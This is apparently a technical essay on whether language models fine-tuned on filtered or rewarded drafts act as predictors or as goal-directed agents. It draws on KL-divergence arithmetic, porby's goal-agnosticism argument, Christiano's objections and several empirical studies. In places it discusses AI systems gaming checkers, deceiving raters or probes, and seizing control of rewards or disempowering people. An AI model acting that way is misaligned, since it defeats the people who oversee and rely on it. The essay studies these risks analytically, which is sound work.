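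A planner would open with "Clearly" half the time, even though "Since" is much more likely to lead to an accepted text, because the planner also has to stay close to the base model. If a model must finish with an accepted text, then from any point onwards its smallest possible KL divergence from the base model is −log V. This follows from Dymetman's result about the closest passing distribution, applied to a partly written text. The minimum is 0.11 nats after "Since" and 2.30 after "Clearly". But always choosing "Since" adds another 2.30 nats at the first word, because the base model seldom chooses it.

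| How often the model opens with "Since" | Cost of the first word | Average cost of the rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, as in the base model | 0 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| 50%, as in the filtered distribution | 0.51 | 1.20 | 1.71 |
| Always | 2.30 | 0.11 | 2.41 |

A planner looking for the most efficient way to guarantee acceptance would therefore open with each word half the time, and a statistician predicting the next accepted draft from a count of earlier ones would also give each word a probability of one half. Because the probabilities are the same, the look-ahead formula can't show whether a tuned model is a planner or a predictor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that "inference" in "control as inference" refers to a computation, not to statistical inference. An engineer can calculate a policy with Bayes' rule even though the "evidence" is an event that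 never happens and that nobody is trying to predict.

### Where accuracy and results come apart

To choose between the views, we need cases where accurate prediction and a good result require different outputs. In the simplest case, two answers pass the checker and get the same reward, but the base model writes the first three times as often as the second. A model that predicts accepted drafts has to keep that three-to-one ratio. If it drifts to one to one, log loss on accepted drafts rises by 0.13 nats, and further training pushes it back. A pass/fail reward alone doesn't correct the drift, as Dymetman's five-answer example showed. A KL penalty does, but at β = 0.01 the drift lowers the objective by only 0.0014, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. A correction this weak hardly supports the claim that training holds the model's probabilities to any set of frequencies.

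The two views differ more sharply when an agent's surroundings are unpredictable. As the lottery example showed, filtering and reinforcement learning can then give different results. Levine shows that conditioning on success in such settings makes an agent optimistic and risk-seeking, because one very good outcome can outweigh many bad ones.

For example, suppose a base model chooses equally often between a safe step that earns 1 and a gamble that earns 10 one time in ten and −5 otherwise, an average loss of 3.5. With β = 1, an editor who keeps transcripts by the exponential rule would keep almost all the lucky gambles and almost none of the safe steps. Gambles would make up 99.9% of the kept transcripts, so a model fine-tuned to predict those transcripts would gamble 99.9% of the time and get terrible results. Reinforcement learning with the same reward and the same β would produce a model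 that takes the safe step 99% of the time. That model would get good results but predict the kept transcripts poorly. For tasks involving chance, the training method therefore determines, at least in the ideal case, whether the developer gets a model that predicts the kept transcripts accurately or one that gets good results.

Scoring mistakes also help distinguish the views. Suppose a base model writes a trick that fools the checker once in a billion drafts, and the checker passes 1% of all drafts. In the filtered distribution, the trick has a probability of one in ten million. A policy that discovered the trick could use it on every attempt without lowering its score, unless a penalty stopped it. If a tuned model did use it every time, treating the model as a predictor of passing drafts would underestimate the trick's frequency by a factor of ten million.

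The diagnosis is harder with graded rewards. OpenAI researchers once accidentally trained a GPT model too far against a score for positive sentiment, and it began to steer every story towards a wedding party. At least once, when the story didn't lead there naturally, the model ended it and started another. An agent pursuing weddings might behave this way, but so might a model that had reached its reweighted target. When β is small enough, the base model's most positive texts make up nearly all of that target, whatever the prompt. Without the base probabilities and the reward of each text, an observer can't tell whether the model reached its target or went beyond it.

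### Whether a policy still contains a predictor

A model that chooses its outputs by their results still has to predict. The model in Christiano's example must arrive at the 80% figure to know whether to say "Probably" or "Almost certainly". Some people therefore reply that selection training leaves the original predictor intact and adds a way of steering its outputs. In the simplest version, proposed in the discussion of Christiano's comment, fine-tuning acts much as if the developer had multiplied all the base model's logits (the raw scores it converts into probabilities) by a constant. If this were the whole effect, raising the temperature would recover the original predictor.

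The look-ahead formula makes the general idea plausible, since the base probability p is still one of its factors. But a network can learn to produce the product q without representing p and V separately, so the formula doesn't guarantee that anyone could recover p from the tuned weights.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama 2 and OLMo base models, both from open model families, with versions tuned by RLHF on nine collections of text, including web pages, scientific papers, recent news and chat data. The tuned models were consistently worse at predicting the next token, even on the instruction and chat data. Li and colleagues then trained both kinds of model further on text from the same collections, but the tuned models still did worse. If they still had the base models' predictive ability, this much retraining didn't recover it.

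They also tested whether the tuned models had only become overconfident. In the Shannon game, a model guesses a missing word, starting with the word it ranks most likely, and its score is the number of wrong guesses. The larger Llama 2 base model made 6.2 wrong guesses on average before it found the last word of a passage, and its tuned version made 8.6. For the smaller model, the figure rose from 7.6 to 10.0. Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant can't change the order of the guesses, so the simplest version of the reply, that tuning only scaled up the logits, is wrong for these models.

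Li and colleagues suggest that the loss may come with the ability to act. In their explanation, a model that has to write several hundred coherent tokens does better if it can predict its later text, so it restricts what that text can be. In 100 responses to the same prompt, the most common ten-token phrase appeared in about 60 on average, often as part of a fixed outline with freer text between the repeated phrases. On their own text, the tuned models gave their top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, against less than 0.7 for the base models. On text written by people, they were slightly less certain than the base models. A predictor of accepted drafts might also produce such repetitive text if accepted drafts resemble one another, so the repetition doesn't show that the models plan.

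The poor scores on ordinary text have a similar weakness as evidence. A model that predicted filtered drafts perfectly would also do worse than the base model on unfiltered web pages, because q differs from p. These results do count against the idea that the tuned model still contains a working predictor of p, but they come from models that are now old and from a limited amount of retraining.

More recent and broader evidence comes from predictions of people's recorded decisions. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 pairs of open models, each a base model and a tuned version from the same developer. They gave the models transcripts of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated matrix games, in which people had made 10,050 decisions. At each decision they recorded the probabilities the model gave to the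 possible choices, such as "accept" and "reject", and measured how well these correlated with what the players did. The base model did better in 213 comparisons and the tuned model in 22.

The researchers also tried to get better predictions from the tuned models by changing the prompt. When they asked the models to predict what a human would do, the base models still won 105 comparisons to 3 in the two kinds of game tested this way. Telling the models to act as a selfish or an emotional player didn't help either. The base models kept a lead of about five to one whether both models in a pair received plain text or the chat format that only the tuned model had learned. If the tuned models can still predict these decisions well, ordinary instructions don't bring out that ability.

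The result was reversed in simpler situations, where tuned models won 57 to 14 on games that people played only once and 62 to 28 on choices between lotteries. They also won 61 to 32 in the first round of the bargaining games, but lost 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. Shapira and colleagues explain that tuning moves a model's predictions towards what people approve of or what theory recommends. People often act that way in a single game, but over several rounds they bluff, retaliate and hold grudges. In the one-shot games, the tuned models' predictions were indeed closer to the Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, with an average correlation of 0.41 against 0.28 for the base models.

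Shapira and colleagues' results rule out a general loss of ability, which would have made the tuned models worse everywhere. They conclude from this that the relevant knowledge survives tuning and only its expression changes. That doesn't follow, because tuning could have damaged only the ability to predict how people respond to a long history of play. The tuned models' wins in simple games also don't show that they predict people well there, since a model that always expected the textbook choice would do well wherever people make that choice.

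A more direct test would be to retrain each tuned model and its base version on a small number of real decisions from repeated games. If the tuned model caught up after a few hundred examples, the knowledge was probably still in its weights, and the prompts had not brought it out. If it needed nearly as many examples as a model that had never learned to predict such decisions, the tuning had probably removed most of that knowledge.

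## The view that only some kinds of selection keep a predictor free of goals

Some writers care more about whether training has given a tuned model its own goals than about how accurately it predicts. The fullest argument about this comes from porby, a pseudonymous author on AI alignment forums. He argues that training on a broad body of text with log loss produces a predictor without goals, and that whether it stays that way depends on how developers then steer it.

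### Weak and strong goal-agnosticism

porby calls such a predictor goal-agnostic. The definition in porby's *FAQ* (2023) has two parts. One is about preferences: nobody can describe the system as having unconditional preferences about states of the outside world. The best description of it is a utility function that values only giving the right output for each input. The other part is about chance: a random sample of the system's behaviour has a negligible probability of being a dangerously capable optimiser that would resist correction. By "negligible" porby means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its cryptographic hash, which is far below 0.1%.

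A system that satisfies only the part about preferences is goal-agnostic in a weak sense. porby's example is a system with a switch that selects between a program that does nothing and one that tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. The system has no unconditional preference about the world, because what it pursues depends on the switch, but it is obviously unsafe, since one of its two settings is disastrous. Everything in a language model's prompt also acts as a switch, but porby compares it to a switch with 10^500 positions, an illustrative number, of which only one selects the harmful program. The strong sense also requires that the bad setting be hard to find.

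A preference can be "unconditional" in the technical sense used here without deciding a choice. In the discussion under the FAQ, porby imagines that he slightly dislikes bread but loves garlic, so he picks garlic bread over cheese. His dislike of bread is still unconditional. He also says that a thermostat is goal-agnostic in an uninteresting way, but that a thermostat set to 72 degrees is not goal-agnostic. Whether a system has a goal therefore depends on whether we count its settings as part of it, which matters a great deal when training writes the settings into the weights.

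No system could satisfy the part about preferences if it is read literally, because outputs are events in the world. Anyone can describe a base model as preferring worlds in which its outputs follow its inputs in the usual way. Conversely, as porby points out, a sufficiently complicated conditional utility function fits any agent, including a ruthless one. The definition therefore needs the condition he gives in a footnote, that the conditional function should be one of the simplest ways to describe the system. "It tries to win" is a much shorter description of a chess engine than a list of its moves in every position. No comparably short description in terms of goals seems to exist for a base model that continues recipes, quarrels and server logs equally well.

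### Why prediction over many sources should leave no goal

porby's argument has two steps. He first considers what a perfect predictor of varied data would be like, and then explains why training should lead towards it.

A perfect predictor of one chess player behaves as if it wanted to win at chess. If it also has to predict a Go player, the only preferences it can have in every context are those the two players share. The sources have less and less in common as the predictor has to cover players of every strength, then all other human writing, then computer programs and records of physical experiments. Many of these sources have goals, but the predictor reproduces each source's goals only where the context calls for them.

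To explain why training would find this predictor, porby uses chess and antichess, a variant in which players try to lose their pieces. Suppose that, in a certain kind of position, chess players make a move that loses the queen 2% of the time and antichess players do so 80% of the time. Suppose also that a network has acquired a general preference for keeping the queen, which doubles the odds of a queen-saving move in both games. It then gives the queen-losing moves probabilities of about 1% in chess and 67% in antichess. These errors raise its log loss by 0.004 nats in chess and 0.044 in antichess. Training therefore weakens the preference in both games, and more strongly in antichess, where the error is larger. A network trained on chess alone could learn to keep the queen regardless of the rules without increasing its loss, because its data would not distinguish "keep the queen" from "keep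 the queen when playing chess".

A network might instead acquire the goal of predicting well and try to make the text easier to predict. Suppose a story continues equally often with a shopping list or a poem, and the model can guess nine of the next ten words of the list but only three of the poem's. Raising the list's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average loss by 0.51 nats and doesn't make the list more frequent, because the training text continues with the poem half the time whatever the model predicts. If the model's choice determined which text followed and a developer rewarded the total number of correct guesses, always choosing the list would score nine instead of an average of six. porby concludes that log loss on fixed text penalises the goal of predicting well, while reinforcement learning for correct predictions over a whole episode permits it.

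As porby acknowledges, cancellation may not remove preferences that all humans share. A predictor trained on all humans might inherit them, and then it would not be strictly goal-agnostic. He is comfortable with that if the shared goals are moderate and everyone endorses them. But people may share preferences they would not endorse on reflection, and most human authors want to stay alive and to get their way. Variety alone therefore doesn't guarantee cancellation, because varied sources can still all lean in the same direction.

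Log loss also doesn't single out one correct prediction when the prediction influences its own outcome. If people act on a forecast, several forecasts may each turn out to be accurate. porby thinks the context nearly always narrows the choice. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems* (2023), he adds that training on a fixed dataset is more robust than training on data the model has influenced. Repeated rounds of sampling and filtering produce data of the second kind.

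### Which kinds of tuning porby trusts

For porby, anything a developer puts in the input, such as an instruction, a few examples or a score, is another condition on the prediction. Log loss still corrects the model's errors under each condition. His main example is the decision transformer, which works like the rating-prompted model that Steiner described but learns from records of play labeled with how much reward the player went on to collect. The network has learned to continue both good and bad games, so porby sees no reason why this training should make it prefer good ones.

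He recommends labeling each quality separately. If a single score adds up niceness and correctness, a request for a high total can produce a very nice answer that is wrong. With two labels, a user can ask for an answer that is nice and incorrect, and a model that has to satisfy such requests must learn to tell the two qualities apart.

Reward training, by contrast, changes the weights so that the desired behaviour no longer depends on a condition in the input. porby wrote in 2023 that GPT-4 and Claude 2 probably departed only slightly from the goal-agnostic ideal. Tuning had made a helpful character the default, but users could still jailbreak the models, which suggested that even this character's values were conditional. He was more worried about heavy reinforcement learning with a rare and distant reward, because a model could earn that reward by pursuing many different goals. If a simulated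 walking figure gets 100 points for reaching a line and nothing otherwise, it may learn to flop along the ground or exploit a bug that launches it sideways. If it also earns points at every step for moving like a recorded person, far fewer strategies succeed.

Porby cites GPT-4's loss of calibration as evidence that tuning can damage a predictor. He doesn't take this as proof that GPT-4 has goals, and he allows that it may be a correct consequence of conditioning on what raters preferred. Calibration is a poor test for goals, since random errors can reduce it without introducing any goal. Even a perfectly calibrated predictor of one particular person would not be goal-agnostic, as the *FAQ* says, because that person has unconditional preferences about the world.

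Fine-tuning on accepted drafts falls between the cases that porby discusses. The filter gives very little information, perhaps one bit per draft, as a rare reward does. But the training then applies log loss to every token of the accepted drafts, which constrains the network almost as tightly as ordinary prediction does. By porby's reasoning, this kind of fine-tuning should therefore be much safer than reinforcement learning with the same checker.

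### Christiano's objections

porby had put part of this case to Paul Christiano in a forum exchange about RLHF. He argued that tuning which doesn't work through conditions biases a model's predictions. If the bias took the form of a misaligned agent, the model itself would be "fighting" its users. A predictor under a condition might write the words of such an agent, but the model that wrote them would have no goals, and porby considered that extra layer of protection valuable.

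Christiano replied that both models produce actions expected to have certain kinds of effects. He asked what the fighting consisted of, and what a developer could do about a conditioned model that they couldn't do about a fine-tuned one. To him the distinction sounded like anthropomorphism or magical thinking. In the same discussion, he said he didn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts human demonstrators instead of internet text. porby agreed, and was concerned only about tuning that isn't equivalent to calibrated prediction of demonstrators.

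Their disagreement was therefore narrower than it first appears. Christiano also accepted that imitation has one simple advantage, because an imitator won't deliberately do anything the demonstrator wouldn't, while a model trained by RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to earn reward. But he thought that conditioning a model of web text on a question like "which action leads to consequence X?" was radically less safe than predicting demonstrations, and brought back almost all the difficulties of reward training. This objection applies directly to decision transformers, because a label for high future reward is a condition on consequences. porby accepts that such a label makes the output pursue the reward, and maintains only that the network producing the output doesn't value the reward.

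porby illustrated the difference with a thought experiment. A developer trains one language model with a reward for internal activity that a truth probe, a tool that reads a network's activations, classifies as honest. The developer then trains a second model to copy the first one's outputs almost perfectly. porby expects the first model to score higher for honesty on the probe, even though both models produce the same text, because the reward shaped only the first model's internal activity to satisfy the probe. The probe's readings on the copy should therefore be more trustworthy.

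This is a good answer to what a developer could do differently, but it is narrower than porby's general claim. The first model hides something because its reward depended on its internals, and most reward training scores only outputs. The prediction about the copy is also less certain if both models start from the same base model, since gradient descent might reproduce the outputs by making similar changes to the weights. Log loss depends only on a model's output probabilities, so if two models can produce the same text by different means, it can't guarantee what happens inside either of them.

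porby makes a related prediction about deception. If a reward-trained agent behaves well in every situation the copy sees and deceptively elsewhere, the copy will probably not reproduce the deception, because its data contain no trace of it. This would be a real advantage of training on another model's outputs. It depends on the filter, though, since drafts that deceive the rater pass into the data as examples of good answers.

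Christiano himself mainly worried about an AI that disempowers people to get a high reward, and an AI with some other ambitious goal that survives training by producing low-loss outputs for strategic reasons. The second could also arise under log loss. porby answers that such a goal would have to develop gradually, and that training would suppress it for as long as the network was too weak to hide it. The most plausible exception he can find, though he doubts every step of it, is that a general search procedure inside the network serves many predictions, becomes aware of the training, and changes its target too quickly for gradient descent to react.

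porby's answer is much weaker for selection training, which starts from a network that is already capable. If a new goal appears at that stage, there may be no long period in which the model is too weak to conceal it. He says reinforcement learning is riskier on top of a capable model, because such a model can learn a lot from a rare reward that would teach an untrained network nothing.

### One filter gives every source the same tilt

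Under selection training, log loss still corrects biases, but only relative to the filtered data. Suppose a rater who has never heard of antichess reviews moves from both chess and antichess. In either game, the rater accepts 60% of the moves that save the queen and 30% of those that lose it.

| Moves in the training data | Share that lose the queen, chess | Share that lose the queen, antichess |
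|---|---|---|
| All moves | 2% | 80% |
| Accepted moves | 1% | 67% |
| Rejected moves | 3.4% | 87.5% |

The accepted moves have exactly the bias that log loss removed in the earlier example, so training on them with log loss creates that bias. A network that kept the original probabilities would have a loss 0.003 nats too high in chess and 0.049 nats too high in antichess. Training would therefore push it towards saving the queen in antichess, where players want to lose it.

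The general reason is visible in the formula for the filtered distribution. If p_s is the distribution of texts from source s, and the same acceptance rule a(y) applies to all of them, then

log(q_s(y)/p_s(y)) = log a(y) − log Z_s.

Log Z_s is the same for every text from a given source, so it doesn't affect the choice among those texts. Every source therefore receives the same adjustment, log a(y). porby's cancellation argument works because a preference held by one source in a thousand contributes almost nothing to what all the sources share. The filter's adjustment applies equally to every source, so adding more sources doesn't dilute it.

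The look-ahead formula complicates this further, because a network that matches accepted drafts has to favour early words that tend to lead to acceptance. porby is still right that the training procedure gives no positive signal for steering towards later tokens, but selection has put that steering into the data the network learns to match.

However, a filter has only a limited effect on the part of the definition about chance, because it can make no text more than 1/Z times as likely as it was before. If a base model behaved as a dangerous optimiser in one draft out of 10^500, fine-tuning on the 1% of drafts that pass a filter would raise this to at most one in 10^498, provided the model matched the filtered distribution. Less extreme behaviour, such as manipulating a rater, may start at one draft in twenty, where even a small multiple matters. A single mild filter could therefore give a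 model an unconditional tilt while keeping the probability of catastrophic behaviour negligible.

Developers could also try to limit the tilt to certain inputs. porby thinks a predictor trained on another predictor's strong chess moves would probably remain goal-agnostic if its training also included many inputs unrelated to chess, with ordinary continuations. By the same reasoning, a developer could filter only the drafts written in a chat format and mix in unfiltered text without that format, so that the model would show the tilt only in that format.

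Two experiments suggest that a tilt learned in one context can spread to others, so such a switch may not contain the effects of tuning. The tuned models that Shapira and colleagues tested did worse on repeated games in plain text as well as in the chat format, and the political shift that Gaebler and colleagues produced spread to topics absent from the fine-tuning data. Neither experiment tested for goals, and the models that Shapira and colleagues tested were not necessarily tuned with mixed-in text.

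### Labels in place of a filter

A developer can use a rater's verdicts as labels, much as Steiner suggested, and train on every draft instead of discarding the rejected ones. The ideal model then produces the filtered distribution, p·a/Z, when given the acceptance label and p·(1 − a)/(1 − Z) when given the rejection label. Mixing these in the proportions Z and 1 − Z gives back p exactly.

In the table, the rater accepts 36% of antichess moves and rejects 64%. The queen is lost in 67% of the accepted moves and 87.5% of the rejected ones, which together give the original 80%. The shift away from losing the queen under one label balances the shift toward losing it under the other, just as the preferences of chess and antichess players balance, so the model as a whole has no preference for saving the queen. This is the best argument for porby's claim that labels preserve goal-agnosticism and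 a filter doesn't.

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak et al., 2023) had tested such labels on small models trained from scratch. Automatic scores were used to mark passages in the training text as good or bad for toxicity, leaks of personal information or code style. When asked for good text, the models produced undesirable content up to ten times less often than ordinary models, and their general abilities hardly suffered. The labels also worked better than ordinary pre-training followed by fine-tuning on the same kind of feedback. These experiments measured what the models wrote, so they don't show whether labels prevented a network from acquiring goals.

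If the user always supplies the label for acceptance, the ideal labelled model and the ideal filtered model write the same text. In porby's terms, a labelled model with a fixed label is a thermostat with a fixed setting. One participant in the discussion with Christiano doubted that such labels would lead to less agentic characters, because the most useful drafts already read as if someone purposeful wrote them, and a model will imitate that author whether it learns from a label or from direct tuning.

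Labels do let a developer see what the tilt consists of, by removing the label or asking for rejected text. With a filter, the developer needs the original base model for this comparison. The labelled model may also behave differently on unfamiliar prompts, since its training required it to represent both good and bad text, whereas a model tuned only on accepted drafts can lose whatever those drafts don't require. porby expects such losses to look more like noise than like a new goal, but he offers no experiment to support this.

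### When a tilt is a preference about the world

A shared tilt is compatible with goal-agnosticism if it concerns only the output. A filter that removes swearing makes a model less likely to swear in every context. We could call this an unconditional preference, but it concerns only the model's own text. The model can satisfy it completely by choosing its words, so the preference creates no reason to influence anything else.

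Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on sales emails that led to a purchase. The base model writes friendly and blunt emails equally often. Most customers buy after 20% of the friendly emails and 5% of the blunt ones, so 80% of the accepted emails to them are friendly. For a smaller group, whom the model can recognise from the prompt, these rates are reversed, so 80% of the accepted emails are blunt. A model that had learned only to be friendly would still write friendly emails to this group 80% of the time, and its average loss on the choice of style there would be 0.83 nats higher than necessary. Training therefore teaches the model to favour whichever style sells better to the customer it is writing to.

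porby has accepted a behavioural definition of wanting, on which a system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. By this definition, the email model has a slight want for sales. And the variety of the data, which was supposed to remove goals, makes this one clearer. With only one type of customer, a model could get by with a rule about tone. The more kinds of customers, products and objections appear in the prompts, the less the accepted emails have in common apart from the purchase.

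The model pursues sales only weakly, however. It still sends the less effective email to one customer in five, because the base model would often have written it and the filter sometimes accepted it. It will threaten customers only if the base model sometimes writes threats and those threats lead to sales. A system that maximised sales would have neither limitation. The danger therefore depends on what the filter responds to and how strongly it selects.

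Human ratings are harder to classify, because a rater judges only the text, but the rater's approval is an event in the world. A tuned model could have learned "write clearly and politely" or "get the rater to approve". These lead to different outputs only where the rater makes mistakes, such as approving a confident answer that is wrong. If the model gives such answers more often than the quality of the writing explains, and adapts them to different raters' weaknesses, then it is simpler to describe the model as preferring approval.

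porby proposed several tests for goals in *Using predictors in corrigible systems*. In the simplest, a researcher takes a large number of existing texts, has the model rewrite the second half of each, and scores the originals and the rewritten versions with many different reward functions. If the model's versions score systematically higher or lower on one of them, the model may be pursuing that goal or avoiding it. For a tuned model, he suggests using the base model's probabilities as an approximate standard of comparison. No one can try every possible reward function, as porby acknowledges, and he had not run the tests when he published the proposal.

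For a model tuned on filtered drafts, these tests would nearly always find something, because the filter is a reward function on which the model should now score higher. To distinguish a style from a preference about the world, a researcher would have to change how the text affects the outcome. For example, the prompt could state that this customer, unlike all those in the training data, buys only after receiving an email in verse. A model that prefers a friendly tone would write as before, while one that prefers sales would switch to verse. But a good predictor of successful emails would also switch to verse, since only an email in verse would succeed with this customer. The test can show what the tilt is about, but not whether the network values the outcome or predicts texts that achieve it.

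### "Scientist AI"

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues reject the assumption, shared by porby and Christiano, that a model of human text is a reasonable foundation. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. One part generates theories that could explain the available data, and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Bengio and colleagues contrast this design with systems that act in the world to imitate or please people.

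Bengio and colleagues object to reward training because the reward may not capture what people want, and because a capable agent may find it easier to take control of the reward than to earn it. They also distrust imitation, because people are agents, and a system that learns to write as people do can learn to deceive and to protect itself as they do. A preference that most human authors share is the exception that porby accepted with little concern, but Bengio and colleagues treat it as a reason not to use a predictor of human text as an adviser at all.

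For a Scientist AI, a sentence in the training data is evidence that somebody wrote it, and the theories have to explain why. If a claim is 80% likely to be true, the system should answer "80%" when asked about it, regardless of how people would have phrased their replies or which reply raters would have preferred. The design therefore doesn't filter for pleasing answers, though training could still use rewards. One method the researchers consider, the generative flow network, trains a model to sample each theory in proportion to a score instead of searching for the highest score. The score then defines a distribution for the model to match, as in Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian account of RLHF, but it measures how plausible a theory is and how well it explains the data rather than whether a rater approves.

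## How much selection an actual population of texts can bear

For almost any tuned model, somebody could invent a filter that turns the base model's drafts into the tuned model's outputs. The method is rejection sampling, as *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* sets out. It needs only a number M such that the tuned model π gives no text more than M times the probability that the base model p gives it. An editor who keeps each draft with probability

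a(y) = π(y)/(M·p(y))

then obtains texts with exactly the frequencies of π, and reads M drafts on average for each one kept. If outputs have a maximum length, a suitable M always exists, because a language model gives every text some probability.

Suppose a base model recommends one brand of toothpaste in 1% of its answers about teeth, and a developer trains it to do so in 90%, changing nothing else. An editor could produce the same mix of answers from the base model by keeping every answer with the recommendation and one in 891 of the others. But nobody used such an editor, and the figure of 891 comes from measuring the finished model. Saying that the model predicts the drafts this editor keeps therefore only redescribes the model's own outputs.

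The claim that a model predicts filtered text therefore rules anything out only if we can name the filter before looking at the model. For example, if the filter is "the answer is correct", the tuned model must keep correct answers at the same frequencies relative to each other. It also can't make any kind of text more than 1/Z times as common as it was before, where Z is the fraction of the original model's answers that are correct.

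Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) give numbers for such a check in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers, and tested it on 120 problems from AIME, an American school competition. The tuned model consistently opens with "Alright", which is not the base model's most likely first word. Making the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest by itself raised its share of correct answers from 10.0% to 13.2%. By the look-ahead formula, keeping only correct drafts should therefore make "Alright" about 1.3 times as common. Because "Alright" is not the base model's most likely first word, its probability there is below one half, so it should open at most about two thirds of the correct drafts. "Correct drafts of the base model" therefore poorly describes how this tuned model begins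 its answers.

### Drafts per accepted text

A well-defined filter can still describe a population of texts that nobody could collect. We can measure how hard the texts are to collect by the number of drafts the base model has to write for each one the editor keeps.

The ratio π/p never exceeds M. KL(π‖p) is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it can't exceed log M, which means M is at least e^KL. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) proves this bound for accept–reject sampling in general. With a pass/fail filter, M equals e^KL because every accepted text becomes exactly 1/Z times as likely. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) accordingly treats a large divergence and a low acceptance rate as the same problem.

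A divergence of 10 nats therefore means about 22,000 drafts for each accepted text, and 30 nats means about 10^13. If eight billion people each wrote one reply a day to the same prompt, they would need more than three years to write 10^13 replies.

With a graded filter, the number of drafts needed per accepted text can be well above e^KL, because the text with the highest ratio determines M. In the example with answers A, B and C, the divergence at β = 1 was 0.25 nats, so e^KL was about 1.3, but the editor needed 4.2 drafts per accepted text. An editor who tolerates small errors can manage with fewer drafts. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) analyses rejection sampling with a cutoff on the ratio, where the unavoidable error is the part of π's probability that lies above the cutoff. If the editor may also change the rule from one draft to the next, a bound in *Adaptive Greedy Rejection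 Sampling* (2023) shows that the logarithm of the number of drafts averages at most KL + 1.69, so the typical number is at most about 5.4 times e^KL.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, found that importance sampling, which reweights drafts instead of discarding them, also needs about e^KL drafts for an accurate estimate. This makes e^KL a reasonable measure of how far a tuned model's texts lie from the base model's ordinary output, whichever method of selection we imagine.

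Measurements of the divergence over whole answers are hard to find. *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* (2025) reports one for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. A version of GPT-2 that wrote film reviews was tuned to write positive ones using direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse texts. Averaged over 512 prompts, the divergence was 6.76 nats, which corresponds to about 860 drafts. The average number of drafts must be at least that large, because prompts with a high divergence raise the average more than prompts with a low divergence reduce it.

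A review is short, but today's reasoning models write thousands of tokens. The divergence of a whole answer is the sum of the divergences at each token, averaged over the tuned model's own answers. Tiny differences at each token can therefore add up to a divergence that would require selecting from an enormous number of drafts.

| Case | KL divergence in nats | Fewest drafts per accepted text |
|---|---|---|
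| Exact filter for correct answers, where the base model is right 10% of the time | 2.3 | 10 |
| GPT-2 tuned towards positive reviews | 6.76 | 860 |
| Answer of 6,500 tokens with 0.001 nats per token | 6.5 | 670 |
| Answer of 6,500 tokens with 0.01 nats per token | 65 | 10^28 |

Reinforcement learning barely changes a model's next-token probabilities at most positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), the Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba compared these probabilities between tuned models and their base model at every position of the tuned models' answers. They were almost identical at more than 83% of positions for a model trained without a KL penalty, and at more than 98% for one trained under tighter constraints. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) finds that the difference between tuned and base models is largest at the start of an answer and then falls sharply.

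A tuned model can diverge greatly from its base model even if the two disagree at few positions. Zhang and colleagues let the base model write and replaced its token with the tuned model's wherever their first choices differed. This happened at about 4% of positions, or roughly 250 times in an average answer. If the base model is split 60 to 40 between two tokens at each of these positions and the tuned model is split 40 to 60, each position adds 0.08 nats. The total is about 20 nats, which corresponds to selecting one draft from half a billion. If the tuned model is nearly certain of its choice, each position adds at least 0.69 nats, and the number of drafts rises to at least about 10^75. But if both models are almost undecided, the total is close to zero, so the number of disagreements alone doesn't determine the divergence.

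*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compared 66 fine-tuned models with the models they came from and found a median divergence of 0.40 bits per byte. At that rate, the divergence over a 100-byte sentence would be 28 nats, equivalent to selecting one draft from about 10^12. This conversion is rough because the rate may be quite different on text that the tuned model writes. The pairs may also include fine-tuning that involved no selection, since they come from the family relationships listed on Hugging Face, a public repository of models.

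KL divergences that put the base model first can't be converted into a number of drafts. *RL's Razor*, for example, reports that reinforcement learning shifts a model less than fine-tuning on outside answers does for the same gain on the new task, and that the size of the shift, measured as KL(base‖tuned), predicts how much the model forgets.

When we do know both the filter and the divergence, we can separate the selection from everything else that training did. If every output of the tuned model passes a pass/fail filter, then

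KL(π‖p) = log(1/Z) + KL(π‖q).

Suppose 10% of the base model's drafts pass a filter, and a tuned model whose drafts always pass is 30 nats from the base model. The filter accounts for 2.3 of those nats. The other 27.7 are the tuned model's distance from the distribution of accepted drafts, and that distance is the error in claiming that the tuned model predicts them.

Some filters define a population that no practical network could reproduce, however long it trained. Kim and colleagues prove this under the standard assumption that P ≠ NP, which means roughly that some puzzles are hard to solve even though their answers are easy to check. They imagine a fast base model that writes such a puzzle followed by a guess at the answer, and a fast filter that keeps only the drafts with right answers. A fast network that matched the accepted drafts would reveal which puzzles have answers, which no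 fast method can do if the assumption holds.

### Selection magnifies the base model's errors

The filtered distribution describes people's writing only if the base model is accurate about the texts the filter selects, which may be very rare. Next-token training barely penalizes errors on rare texts. If people write a certain kind of reply once in 10^13 times and the base model does so once in 10^10, the error raises its log loss by only about 10^−10 nats. But if the filter keeps only such replies, they make up all of the tuned model's output.

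More common errors can also take over. Suppose 1% of a base model's drafts are artefacts that no person would write, such as confident summaries of articles that don't exist, and that the other 99% have the same frequencies as human writing. This costs the base model only 0.01 nats of log loss. If the raters accept artefacts 100 times as often as ordinary drafts, the artefacts' share of the accepted texts is

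0.01 × 100/(0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1) = 50%.

The tuned model now has an excess loss of 0.70 nats in predicting the human texts that the raters would accept, about 70 times the original error. It may still predict accepted drafts perfectly, but the more ambitious claim that it predicts what people write has failed.

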